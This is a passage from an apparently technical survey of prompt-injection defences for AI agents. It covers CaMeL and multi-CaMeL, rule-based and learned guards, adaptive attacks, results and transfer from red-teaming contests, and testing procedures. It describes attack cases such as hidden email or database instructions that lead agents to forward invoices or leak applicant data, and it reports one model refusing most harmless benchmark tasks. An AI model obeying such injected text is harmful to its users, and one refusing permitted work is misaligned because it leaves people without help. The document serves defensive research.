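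1. The planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails, web pages or files. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of the Python language, that determines which tools the agent will call and in what order.
2. The interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It stores their results in variables, whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. When the program needs a fact from a text, such as a date or an address, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
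4. The interpreter attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value. They record where the value came from and who may read it, as *ToolFence* (2026) explains.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short function that examines the call's arguments and their labels. According to TechSpot, the interpreter can then block a sensitive call or ask the user to confirm it.

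Suppose a user asks the agent to send a draft contract to the address given in the latest email. The planning model might write this program:

```
email = get_last_email()
address = quarantined_model("Find the address for the contract", email)
contract = read_file("draft_contract")
send_email(to=address, attachment=contract)
```

Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward all invoices to an outsider. An ordinary agent might obey, because it chooses its next action after reading the email. With CaMeL, the program has no step that forwards invoices, and nothing in the email can add one. This property is called control-flow integrity, which means the agent makes only the tool calls that a plan based on trusted information allows.

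The attacker can still influence the value of `address`. If the hidden text leads the quarantined model to return the attacker's address, the program runs as written and sends the contract to the attacker. Only a policy can prevent this. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical study of such defences, describes a policy that allows a message with a secret body to go only to recipients on an approved list. Applied to attachments, this policy would block the email to the attacker, but it would also block one to a genuine new supplier until someone added the supplier to the list. Another policy in the paper requires the subject and body to come from trusted sources, so an agent under that policy couldn't send anyone a summary of an email from outside.

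### What the separation leaves open

CaMeL trusts the user's request and the tool descriptions, so it doesn't protect against a malicious user or an attacker who has altered a description. The planning model can also write a bad plan even without an attack.

Untrusted data can also determine which part of a plan the agent carries out. If the program pays an invoice marked "approved" and otherwise asks the user, an attacker only has to write "approved" on the invoice to get it paid. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. Branch steering doesn't violate control-flow integrity, because the payment was already in the plan.

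The labels can also be wrong. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to false and changes it to true only if an email contains a certain word. When the word is missing, `urgent` keeps its trusted label, even though its value depends on the email. *The LLMbda Calculus* identified this gap in CaMeL's interpreter. It also found that the way CaMeL retries failed programs can reveal information about protected data.

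The limit on what injected text can do is the same for every planning model, but the agent's usefulness varies with the model. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested CaMeL and similar defences on 15 open-weight models, 13 of them with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters. CaMeL's programs failed to run in up to 68% of episodes.

### When one agent gives instructions to another

Many systems have a central agent, the orchestrator, that passes parts of a job to other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether such a system is secure if every agent in it runs CaMeL. Their orchestrator could call a database agent and a notification agent, which could send emails and messages on the chat service Slack. The user asked the orchestrator to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address.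 The attack succeeded as follows:

1. The database agent ran one query and returned the result, which its planning model never saw.
2. The orchestrator's quarantined model summarised the result. The orchestrator's planning model saw neither the result nor the summary.
3. The orchestrator's program inserted the summary into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it to Julie.
4. The notification agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request. Its planning model therefore read the injected instruction as trusted text and wrote a plan that sent both the Slack message and the attacker's email.

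Each agent followed its own plan, but text that the orchestrator treated as untrusted became an instruction to the notification agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

They also prove that the weakness exists in any system of two or more agents, arranged in a tree, in which at least one tool returns untrusted text. If the agent with that tool can call another agent, some request will lead it to include the tool's output in its instructions to that agent. If it has no agent to call, its caller can call it twice and include the first answer in the second instruction. In both cases, untrusted text reaches a planning model. The proof assumes that the agents are flexible enough to write such plans, and it doesn't show how often they do.

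Running CaMeL on each agent still stops some attacks. In one known attack, public data leads a database agent to open a private database. The attack can't work if the agent has fixed its plan before it reads the data, and it failed in all five trials. Five trials are weak evidence on their own, so the argument from the design matters more.

### A separate channel for data

Peters-Gill and colleagues propose a joint protocol, multi-CaMeL, in which every call between agents has two parts. The first is a message containing the instructions, which the receiving agent's planning model reads. The second is a set of variables containing the data, which the planning model can refer to by name but can't read. In the example, the message would ask the notification agent to send the attached summary to Julie, and the summary would be in a variable. Julie might still receive the injected text, but no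 planning model would read it.

The interpreter enforces this separation, because a planning model might otherwise paste data into a message. No message may depend on the output of a tool, so only trusted information can shape an agent's plan. Labels stay attached to values as the values pass between agents, so a policy on secret data can apply even when one agent reads a file and another sends the email.

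To test the protocol, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided the tools of the AgentDojo benchmark among two to four agents and added an orchestrator. Each model faced 949 attacked tasks and 97 harmless ones:

| Model | Attacks that succeed, no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed, no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
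| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 44.1% | 35.5% |

Nearly all the improvement in security came from running CaMeL on each agent. The rates imply that about nine of 4,745 attacks still succeeded at that stage, and all of them involved boundary laundering. The 0.2% average may understate the weakness, because the attacks come from a benchmark for single agents. An attacker who knew how the agents communicate could target the boundary directly.

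On average, the agents completed about half as many harmless tasks with multi-CaMeL as without any protection. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks, which makes its results hard to interpret. On the other 45, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%. The average drop was also smaller on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment, where completion fell from 79.5% to 57.9% with CaMeL on each agent and to 54.7% with multi-CaMeL.

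Most failures occurred because the agent had to write its plan before seeing any data. If a search result showed that the job needed another step, an ordinary agent could add it, but a CaMeL agent could only follow the paths already in its program. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for other dates, and the caller's program continued without detecting the mismatch.

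With CaMeL, GPT-5.5 lost 20.6 points on a test in which no attack had succeeded against it even without protection. These results alone would favor running it without CaMeL. The case for CaMeL depends on attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that participants in a large public contest found successful attacks against every leading model tested.

The protocol covers only trees of agents, in which each agent has one caller. Agents that share a memory or exchange messages as equals would need further rules. Harm that agents cause together while following legitimate instructions calls for other measures, such as rules for sharing losses.

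### Guards that check each action

CaMeL changes how an agent plans. A guard can instead check each action before it happens, leaving the agent free to plan as it goes. Rule-based guards do this check with fixed code, and learned guards do it with a trained model.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested rule-based guards ("symbolic guardrails") on agents for airline bookings, in-car functions and medical records. One airline rule forbids cancelling a flight that the customer has already taken. The original benchmark states this rule only in the agent's prompt, but the guard looks up the booking and rejects the cancellation. Without guards, agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model, the tools and whether the user was trying to trick them.

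The guards didn't make the agents less useful. GPT-5 completed 72% of the in-car tasks with them and 59% without. On the airline tasks, it completed 70% with them and 68% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that the guards help because they explain each rejection, so the agent can try a permitted alternative.

Xiong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureGARD*, wrote rules for general kinds of action, such as sending a file, so that one rule can cover many tools. Their guard allows an action if its conditions hold, forbids it if it exceeds what the user authorised, and otherwise makes it wait while the agent looks for the missing information. In one example, the user asks the agent to send a payroll file to Dora, and an injected email gives a false address described as verified. The guard doesn't accept this as proof, so the action waits.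 The agent then looks up Dora in the contacts and finds a different address, and the guard forbids the original action.

Xiong and colleagues used practice runs on AgentDojo to add 24 rules to an initial set, then applied the full set unchanged to two other benchmarks, ASB and AgentDyn. On ASB with GPT-4o-mini, adding the 24 rules reduced the attack success rate from 4.3% to zero. This is evidence that rules can carry over to tools that weren't used to develop them.

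In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to judge each tool call. Their training examples include groups that share the same history up to a critical step, where the agent either takes a dangerous action, refuses, or continues safely. Other examples show harmless uses of the same tools. The guard therefore can't do well just by recognising the setting or the tool. Some of the injection filters discussed earlier failed because they relied on cues like these. An early version trained on only two kinds of risk correctly judged 74.9% of cases from six other kinds, compared with 76.8% for a version trained on all eight.

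*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system that combines code with learned judgement. When a language model detects a new risk, it writes a small program to check for that risk. EVOLVE audits the program and stores it in a library for reuse, and a language model makes the final decision. In the paper's tests, EVOLVE mostly classified requests and records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe, so the results don't directly measure how many live attacks it would stop.

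### Where performance dropped

| Guard | Models tested | Benchmarks | Weakest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic guardrails | Two on airline tasks, one on the others | Three, each with its own tools | Code can't enforce 40% of the medical-record rules |
| SecureGARD | Five on AgentDojo, two on the others | Three, two of them with unfamiliar tools | 20% to 27% of harmless AgentDyn tasks completed |
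| StepGuard | One agent model in live tests | Three live, five with recorded cases | 9.3% of AgentDyn attacks succeeded |
| EVOLVE | Four, running the guard itself | Three with cases to classify | 78.2% accuracy with a frozen library |

StepGuard reduced the attack success rate from 25.1% to 1.2% on AgentDojo, but only from 21.2% to 9.3% on AgentDyn, where tasks change as the agent works. On AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, the score for malicious actions fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but task completion also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%. All the live tests used the same agent model, so they can't show how much StepGuard's performance depends on the agent it protects.

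SecureGARD kept the attack success rate at zero on AgentDyn, but agents using it completed far fewer harmless tasks. GPT-4o-mini's completion rate fell from 46.7% without a guard to 20.0% with SecureGARD, and Qwen3.8-Flash's fell from 73.3% to 26.7%. With CaMeL, which has to plan before it sees how the environment changes, neither model completed any harmless tasks.

The value of SecureGARD's zero also depends on the model. Unprotected, GPT-4o-mini fell for 50.0% of AgentDyn attacks and Qwen3.8-Flash for 2.2%. If one task in a hundred contains an attack, the guard pays off for GPT-4o-mini when a successful attack is more than about 53 times as bad as an unfinished task. For Qwen3.8-Flash, the figure is about 2,100. The same guard on the same tools could thus be a sensible choice for one agent and a poor one for another, even though both would show an attack success rate of zero. (The figure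 for Qwen would fall if attackers found better attacks than those in the benchmark.)

EVOLVE's F1 scores stayed between 0.86 and 0.92 across three benchmarks and four models. ShieldAgent, a rival guard, scored 0.83 on one benchmark and 0.18 on another. But EVOLVE kept adding programs to its library during the tests. When Yang and colleagues froze the library and gave it to GPT-4o, accuracy on 252 cases was 78.2%, compared with 94.4% for the full system. The frozen test used a simpler procedure, which may explain part of the drop. The published rates imply that GPT-4o with the frozen library flagged 53 of the 97 safe cases. The library came from the cases it was tested on, so it might do worse on new ones.

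### Which zeros the design guarantees

Hong and colleagues' guards reject every call that breaks one of their coded rules, so the researchers didn't need to count violations with the guards switched on. This guarantee holds for any model, but it covers only the rules they implemented and relies on the information each check receives. Before a cancellation, the guard compares the ticket's owner with a customer number the agent supplies. If an impostor persuaded the agent to enter the owner's number, the check would pass. A harness could prevent this by taking the number from the customer's login.

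Multi-CaMeL guarantees that no tool output can add a step to any agent's plan, but only if the interpreter tracks every dependency. The current interpreter inherits CaMeL's gap in labelling, so the 0.0% attack success rate is partly a test result rather than something the design guarantees. With 949 attacks per model, the 95% confidence interval for each model extends to 0.4%, and it applies only to attacks like those in the benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran every test without policies on data, so the results don't show how well such policies would prevent theft or how many more tasks they would block.

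SecureGARD's zero successful attacks are also an observed result, not a guarantee. In 421 of 477 attacked runs with GPT-4o-mini, the system altered at least one tool result before applying its rules, which probably removed many of the injected instructions. The agent still proposed an action that served the attack in 38 runs. The rules stopped or delayed such an action in 13 runs, but one went ahead in 26. None of the actions that went ahead achieved the attacker's goal, but a different attack might need only one such action to succeed.

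The learned guards offer no guarantee, and Zheng and colleagues say so for StepGuard. EVOLVE's checks are code, but a language model writes and selects them and weighs their results. On average, more than 20% of the new programs contained security flaws before the audit. With DeepSeek, the audit reduced the share of flawed programs for coding tasks from 44.8% to 8.2%, according to an AI judge.

### Who writes the rules

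Critics can object that rules only move the problem from the model to whoever writes the policies, since a developer with hundreds of tools to cover is bound to forget something. Such a mistake is worse in one respect when the rules are independent of the model, because every agent in the population then lacks the same rule.

Letting the agent's own model write the rules doesn't solve this. Xu and colleagues tested three such defences on 15 models, and the rules let attacks through on 14, 13 and 11 of them. Most of these models were small, and larger ones might write better rules, but the protection would still depend on the model.

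The best answer to the objection is that most of the necessary rules seem simple. Hong and colleagues examined 126 requirements from their three benchmarks and judged that code could enforce 93. For 88 of those, simple checks were enough, such as comparing two values or asking the user to confirm. However, each benchmark concerns agents with one kind of job, and AI models wrote the medical requirements. Hong and colleagues also left out ten enforceable medical rules because they lacked the expertise to specify details such as the right dosage units. They reviewed 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents, which can do almost anything on a computer, and found no comparable set of rules in any of them. The evidence that policy writing is manageable therefore doesn't extend to such agents.

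Developers can also write fewer rules. SecureGARD's rules apply to kinds of action, and *ToolFence* describes a system that reviews a missing permission once and then reuses the decision. Xu and colleagues' CapLite derives its policy from the tools' existing technical descriptions. It decides on every action that changes something before it reads any tool output, and it requires the user's request to state details such as the recipient and the amount. Injected text therefore can't add or redirect a payment. But CapLite couldn't send the contract in the earlier example, because the address appears only in the email. Under attack, it completed 29.0% of tasks, about the same as CaMeL's 27.2%, while processing less than a fifth as much text.

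Systems with several agents need more detailed rules. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) gives the example of an agent that repairs code and another that runs it. The first needs permission to change files and the second doesn't, so a single policy for the whole task would give one of them the wrong permissions.

Code can't enforce some requirements, such as using a neutral tone, avoiding unsupported statements or judging what a customer means. One airline rule allows the agent to offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it. A developer could block the offer until the customer types the word "compensation", but then the agent couldn't offer it to a customer who asks for "money back". Hong and colleagues recommend learned guards for requirements like these. If the harness carries out an action only when both the coded rules and the learned guard allow it, the learned guard's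 mistakes can't weaken what the rules guarantee, although its false alarms will still interrupt some legitimate work.

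## Testing with attacks that adapt and carry over between agents

Safety training and learned guards offer no guarantee, so developers have to test them, and the results depend heavily on the attacks they use. Most benchmarks use static attacks, written before the defence existed. A developer can adjust a defence until it stops all of them, but real attackers would then try something else. Testing only with static attacks therefore tends to make a defence look safer than it is.

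In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared static attacks with adaptive ones, which a program revised after seeing how the defended agent responded. They tested seven defences, including PIGuard, on AgentDojo tasks and recorded the highest attack success rate for each defence. The average of these rates rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on the small open model Qwen3-4B, and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B. Some defences that had stopped most static attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones.

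Part of this gap may come from the choice of cases. Adaptive attacks take a lot of resources to run, so He and colleagues used 420 cases for the static attacks but only 40 for the adaptive ones, all picked from cases where the model was vulnerable. An adaptive attacker can always fall back on the static attacks, so the true rate over all 420 cases must be at least 21.7%, but we can't tell from these results how much higher it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) supports the general conclusion, because adaptive attacks defeated defences whose developers had reported almost no successful attacks. Adaptive attacks also accounted for most of the successes in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026).

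He and colleagues also propose a defence, RETA, which trains the model to check whether each action follows from the user's task. Six adaptive attacks succeeded against it 2.92% of the time on one model and 3.75% on the other. These rates match 7 and 9 successes in 240 runs (six attacks on each of 40 cases). If every success was on a different case, an attacker who tried all six attacks would have succeeded in 17.5% of cases on the first model and 22.5% on the second. A test should therefore report how often at least one attack works, as well as the average for each attack.

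### A public contest against 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which human participants adapted the attacks. The security company Gray Swan ran the contest, called the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded.

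Each scenario began with an agent partway through a job, such as sorting a user's email. The participant saw the conversation so far and the exact harmful action to bring about, then wrote one piece of text that the agent would read. The agent then took one turn, which could include several tool calls. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI judge checked that the agent's final reply gave no sign of the attack.

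Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The relative difference is smaller when counted by scenario. Participants found at least one successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the two main rounds, and on Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Successes also accumulated at a fairly steady pace for every model, so there was little sign that participants were running out of attacks.

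Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents with specialised tools, 3.13% on agents that used a computer through its screen, and 2.51% on coding agents. Some models failed more often when using a computer than when using specialised tools, including Opus 4.5 (1.1% compared with 0.6%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2% compared with 8.9%). The low rate for coding doesn't prove that coding agents are safer, because the coding scenarios came from transcripts of real sessions, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen more text like this in their safety training.

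A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across the models, the correlation between the science score and the attack success rate was −0.31, which could easily be due to chance.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because real attackers seldom know as much about an agent's conversation and tools as the participants did. However, the rates count every attempt, including those by beginners, so a skilled attacker with the same information could do better. Participants also chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. Most models ran without extended reasoning, and the organisers asked vendors to switch off additional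 filters. The rates are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting failures in a finished product.

### Which attacks carry over to other models

After the contest, the organisers selected 2,679 successful attacks, taking at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. They replayed these attacks on all 13 models and on two others. The results form a transfer matrix, in which each row is the model an attack originally broke and each column is a model it was replayed on. Some of the rows are:

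| Attacks that had broken | Success on Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | 50% or more | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 10% | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | More than 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on weaker models |

Attacks that broke robust models usually worked on weaker ones, but attacks that broke weak models seldom worked on robust ones. For example, none of the attacks that broke Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that to get past strong safety training, an attack needs to exploit a general weakness in how models follow instructions, whereas simpler attacks are enough for a weaker model.

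The contest's format may also explain part of the pattern. Participants could find an attack that worked on one model and then adapt it to others, so some of the 44 attacks may have been developed on weaker models. With so few attacks, each transfer rate is uncertain by roughly 12 to 15 percentage points in either direction. But the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, because it also appeared in an earlier contest with other models and scenarios.

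*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes that contest, in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and Gray Swan reported success rates of 1.47% to 6.49% for individual models. Attacks on the more robust models again carried over best, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on Gray Swan's contests, Zou said that 15% to 50% of attacks carried over between models.

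### What this means for choosing test attacks

The source of the attacks can change a test result as much as the agent does. Opus 4.5 failed against about 67 of the 2,679 replayed attacks, or 2.5%. At least 22 of those 67 were among the 44 attacks that had broken it before, although those 44 made up less than 2% of the set. Its attack success rate would have been at most about 1.7% without those 44 attacks, and zero with only the attacks from Qwen3 VL.

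Models' robustness rankings can also change. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly the least robust model during the contest, but in the replay, attacks succeeded more often on Nova 1 Premier (51%) and Qwen3 VL (53%) than on Gemini 2.5 Pro (45%).

A developer with a limited number of runs should therefore start with attacks that have broken the most robust models available. Their failure is much better evidence of safety than the failure of attacks taken from a weak model. Published attacks can be especially misleading. As a sensible precaution, the organisers released 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL that had all failed on every closed model, so anyone who tests a closed model with them should expect a success rate close to zero.

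However, attacks from the strongest model are not enough for testing the others. Between 19% and 56% of the 44 attacks failed on each of the other models, and these models had weaknesses of their own. The most effective approaches also differed between tool use, coding and computer use, and to some extent between model families. Each important agent configuration should therefore also be tested with attacks developed directly against it.

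### Newer models and later attacks

A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful as models improve. In 2025, most models failed in nearly every scenario within ten attempts using attacks from that year's contest. By mid-2026, according to Anthropic, Claude models had scored at or near the best possible on that benchmark for several releases, so it no longer showed differences between them. The security vendor PromptArmor describes its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, as the only one known to have produced a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon.

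In July 2026, Anthropic reported results from a newer Gray Swan round with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, selected because they carried over well between models. With 15 attempts, an attacker would succeed 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers would succeed more often against the smaller GPT-5.6 models, at 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. The Claude models ran without extra safeguards, while the others may have had some.

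OpenAI's own test ranked its three models in the opposite order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. The differences in OpenAI's test are small, and the two tests used different attacks. Still, a buyer who saw only one test could misjudge which model is safest for a given use.

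Anthropic also ran tests with stronger attackers, who made 200 attempts in each coding and computer-use scenario and 10 in each browser scenario. The table compares them with the fixed attacks. The last three columns count the scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, with extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards:

| Model | Fixed attacks, 15 attempts | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
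|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 13 of 40 | 1 of 14 | 11 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 8 of 40 | 4 of 14 | 71 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 23 of 40 | 7 of 14 | 81 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 7 of 40 | 4 of 14 | 9 of 129 |

Mythos 5 looked more than twice as safe as Sonnet 5 on the fixed attacks, but it failed in almost eight times as many scenarios in the browser test, where attackers could adapt. The fixed-attack results gave no sign of this reversal. The attackers' ability to adapt may not be the only reason for it, because the browser test also used a different harness and different tasks.

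The coding results may understate the risk because Gray Swan's automated attacker had practised on the same scenarios against earlier models, not the ones being tested. The results therefore measure transfer more than full adaptation. The Decoder reported that attackers succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios against Opus 5. That configuration had two safeguards, one checking incoming text and the other checking outgoing actions. Without them, attackers succeeded in 11 scenarios.

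Safeguards didn't help every model equally. In the coding test, a filter on incoming text reduced the share of attack attempts that succeeded from 0.56% to 0.18% for Opus 5 and from 7.03% to 2.09% for Opus 4.8. For Mythos 5, the share fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of scenarios with a success rose from 8 to 11. The counts are small, but a developer shouldn't assume that a filter will stop the same share of attacks on every model.

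### Fixing the attacker's budget

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts allowed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, the success rate against Opus 4.5 was 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The success rate against the same model was 0.5% in the Arena, where most attempts were less well chosen.

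It isn't possible to calculate the later figures from the first one. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability r, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − r)^k.

With r = 4.7%, this gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, well above the measured 63%. The gap is probably because some scenarios are much easier to break than others, so later attempts often succeed only where earlier ones already had. The developer therefore has to measure the rate at each number of attempts that matters.

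The number of attempts a realistic test should allow depends on how attackers reach the agent. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts against one company's agent increase the chance of detection. But an attacker who plants an attack on a public web page gets one attempt at every agent that reads the page. At 0.2% per attempt, the success rate of the fixed attacks against Opus 5, a page read by 10,000 such agents would compromise about 20 of them.

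Attempts also differ in cost. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, therefore measure an attacker's effort in computing operations. For each number of attempts k, they calculate two quantities:

R(k) = share of harmful requests that succeed within k attempts

C(k) = average computation spent on each request by then

Plotting R against C gives a risk-compute curve. A useful summary of the curve is the amount of computation at which R first reaches 50%. For jailbreaks of the open model Qwen2.5-7B, reaching 50% took 22.8 trillion operations per request with ready-made templates and 399.7 trillion with a method that uses the model's weights to search for an attack. Ten attempts with one method can therefore use far more computation than ten with the other.

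The difference matters less if both methods take little computing time. The weight-based search took roughly 3 to 10 hours on one graphics card for 200 requests, or one to three minutes per request. Computing cost alone would probably not deter someone from attacking a model of this size. That cost also excludes the time of skilled people, who found the attacks in both contests.

Ehghaghi and colleagues also show why a test needs more than one kind of attacker. Additional safety training for Qwen3-4B reduced the success rate within ten attempts from 98% to 75% for attacks that an AI repeatedly rewrote. But it increased the success rate of the weight-based search from 36% to 67%. A developer who tested only with the rewriting attack would have recorded an improvement and missed the increased vulnerability to the search.

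### When many agents share a weakness

Average failure rates don't show whether agents fail on the same attacks. Suppose a company runs ten agents, each of which fails against 2% of attacks, and an attacker sends every attack to all ten. The failures might be independent, or all ten agents might fail on exactly the same attacks. In between, half of each agent's failures might come from a weakness that all ten share:

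| | Independent failures | Half from a shared weakness | All on the same attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of agents that fail per attack | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 18.3% | 10.6% | 2% |
| Chance that all ten fail | Practically zero | 1% | 2% |

Which column is worst depends on how the damage arises. If one compromised agent can leak a password that all ten use, independent failures are worse, because they give the attacker more ways in. If the agents check one another's work and harm occurs only when at least six fail, the chance of harm is about 1 in 80 million with independent failures but 1 in 50 when all ten fail together.

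A shared weakness also helps an attacker who can practise on one of the models. An attack that works on that model has a 2% chance of working on each other agent if failures are independent, and works on all of them if failures are fully shared. The Arena results lie between these extremes. At the measured transfer rates, an attack that had broken Opus 4.5 would break about four to seven of nine agents running other models in the same scenario.

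One group of 63 nearly identical attacks from a single participant worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both answered a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On questions with four options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. The study didn't involve attacks, but it suggests that models from different developers can have similar blind spots.

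Mixing models is therefore only a partial remedy. If a company running ten Opus 4.5 agents replaced nine of them with other models from the Arena, all ten would be less likely to fail together. But more agents would fail on average, because all the other models had higher attack success rates. A safeguard that works differently, such as a coded rule on payments, avoids this problem because the company can add it without replacing a robust model with a weaker one.

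### A test procedure

The following procedure combines these lessons for a developer who wants to test a safety measure on a population of agents:

1. Write down what counts as a successful attack, what the attacker knows and which configurations the measure must protect. Judge success by the agent's actions, not its messages.

2. Hold back whole families of attacks and whole configurations. A random split would put some of the 63 nearly identical attacks in development and others in the final test. Attacks that share a template or an author should stay together. Holding back both attacks and configurations gives four separate results:

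| | Configurations used in development | Configurations held back |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack families used in development** | Performance on the original problem | Transfer to new agents |
| **Attack families held back** | Protection against new attacks | Protection when both change |

3. Replay stored attacks on every configuration, starting with those that broke the most robust models. Each attack should run several times, because many of the Arena's attacks failed when the organisers replayed them on the model they had originally broken. An attack that works half the time will go unnoticed in 50% of single runs but only 3% of sets of five.

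4. Let an attacker adapt to each important configuration with the measure switched on. Fix the budget in advance, including the number of attempts, the computation, the hours of human work and the attacker's access to the defence. Use the same budget with the measure switched off, so that the difference reflects the measure and not a change in effort.

5. Report results by model, harness, setting and attack family, since in HarnessRisk, for example, a change of harness could quadruple a model's attack success rate. For each group, give the share of successful attempts and the share of scenarios with at least one success, for budgets such as 1, 10 and 100 attempts. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 had almost the same success rate per attempt in coding (0.56%) and computer use (0.54%), but the successes came from 13 of 40 scenarios in coding and from only one of 14 in computer use. The report should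 also include the number of independent cases, which any statistical bound will need, and the share of ordinary tasks completed.

6. Count how often pairs of agents fail on the same attack. If two agents each fail on 2% of 10,000 attacks, independent failures would overlap on about 4 attacks, while a completely shared weakness would produce 200. A high count means that the two agents provide little backup for each other against those attacks.

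7. Replace the held-back attacks regularly, and always after using them to improve the measure. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, likewise argues that security tests must keep changing because real attackers keep looking for new methods and tailor them to particular defences.

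## Bounding the failure rate for the whole population

A test shows how often a safety measure failed on the cases tested. A certificate is a bound on the failure rate that holds, with stated confidence, for a stated population. A developer can obtain one by measuring the loss on a sample and then allowing for every population close to that sample. This can cover cases that nobody sampled, but it requires a way to measure how far apart two cases are. The developer can also define the population exactly, draw independent cases from it and count the failures. This method doesn't require a distance measure, but the bound doesn't apply to cases outside the defined population.

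### Covering every population near the sample

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, measured closeness with the Wasserstein distance. Think of two populations as two heaps made from the same amount of sand. The distance is the cost of the cheapest plan for reshaping one heap into the other, where moving sand from case z₀ to case z costs c(z, z₀) per unit. A common choice for c is the squared distance between the two cases. In symbols,

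W(P, Q) = min over transport plans of E[c(Z, Z′)],

where a transport plan pairs each case Z from P with a case Z′ from Q.

In the earlier ambiguity sets, populations differed only in how common each listed case was. A Wasserstein set contains every population within distance ρ of the sample, so the cases themselves can change too. For example, it might include a population where every tool output is slightly longer than in the sample, or one where a tiny share of outputs are ten times as long.

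Nobody can check all these populations one by one, so Sinha and colleagues put a price γ on movement. For each sampled case z₀, they compute a penalised loss,

φ_γ(z₀) = max over z of [ℓ(z) − γ c(z, z₀)],

where ℓ(z) is the loss in case z. An imaginary adversary may move the case to wherever the loss is higher, but has to pay for the move. The highest average loss over all populations within distance ρ of Q then equals

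min over γ ≥ 0 of [γρ + E φ_γ(Z₀)], with Z₀ drawn from Q.

This result replaces a search over whole populations with a small search around each case and a choice of one number, γ. Every value of γ gives a valid upper bound, and the best value gives the exact answer.

### A one-dimensional example

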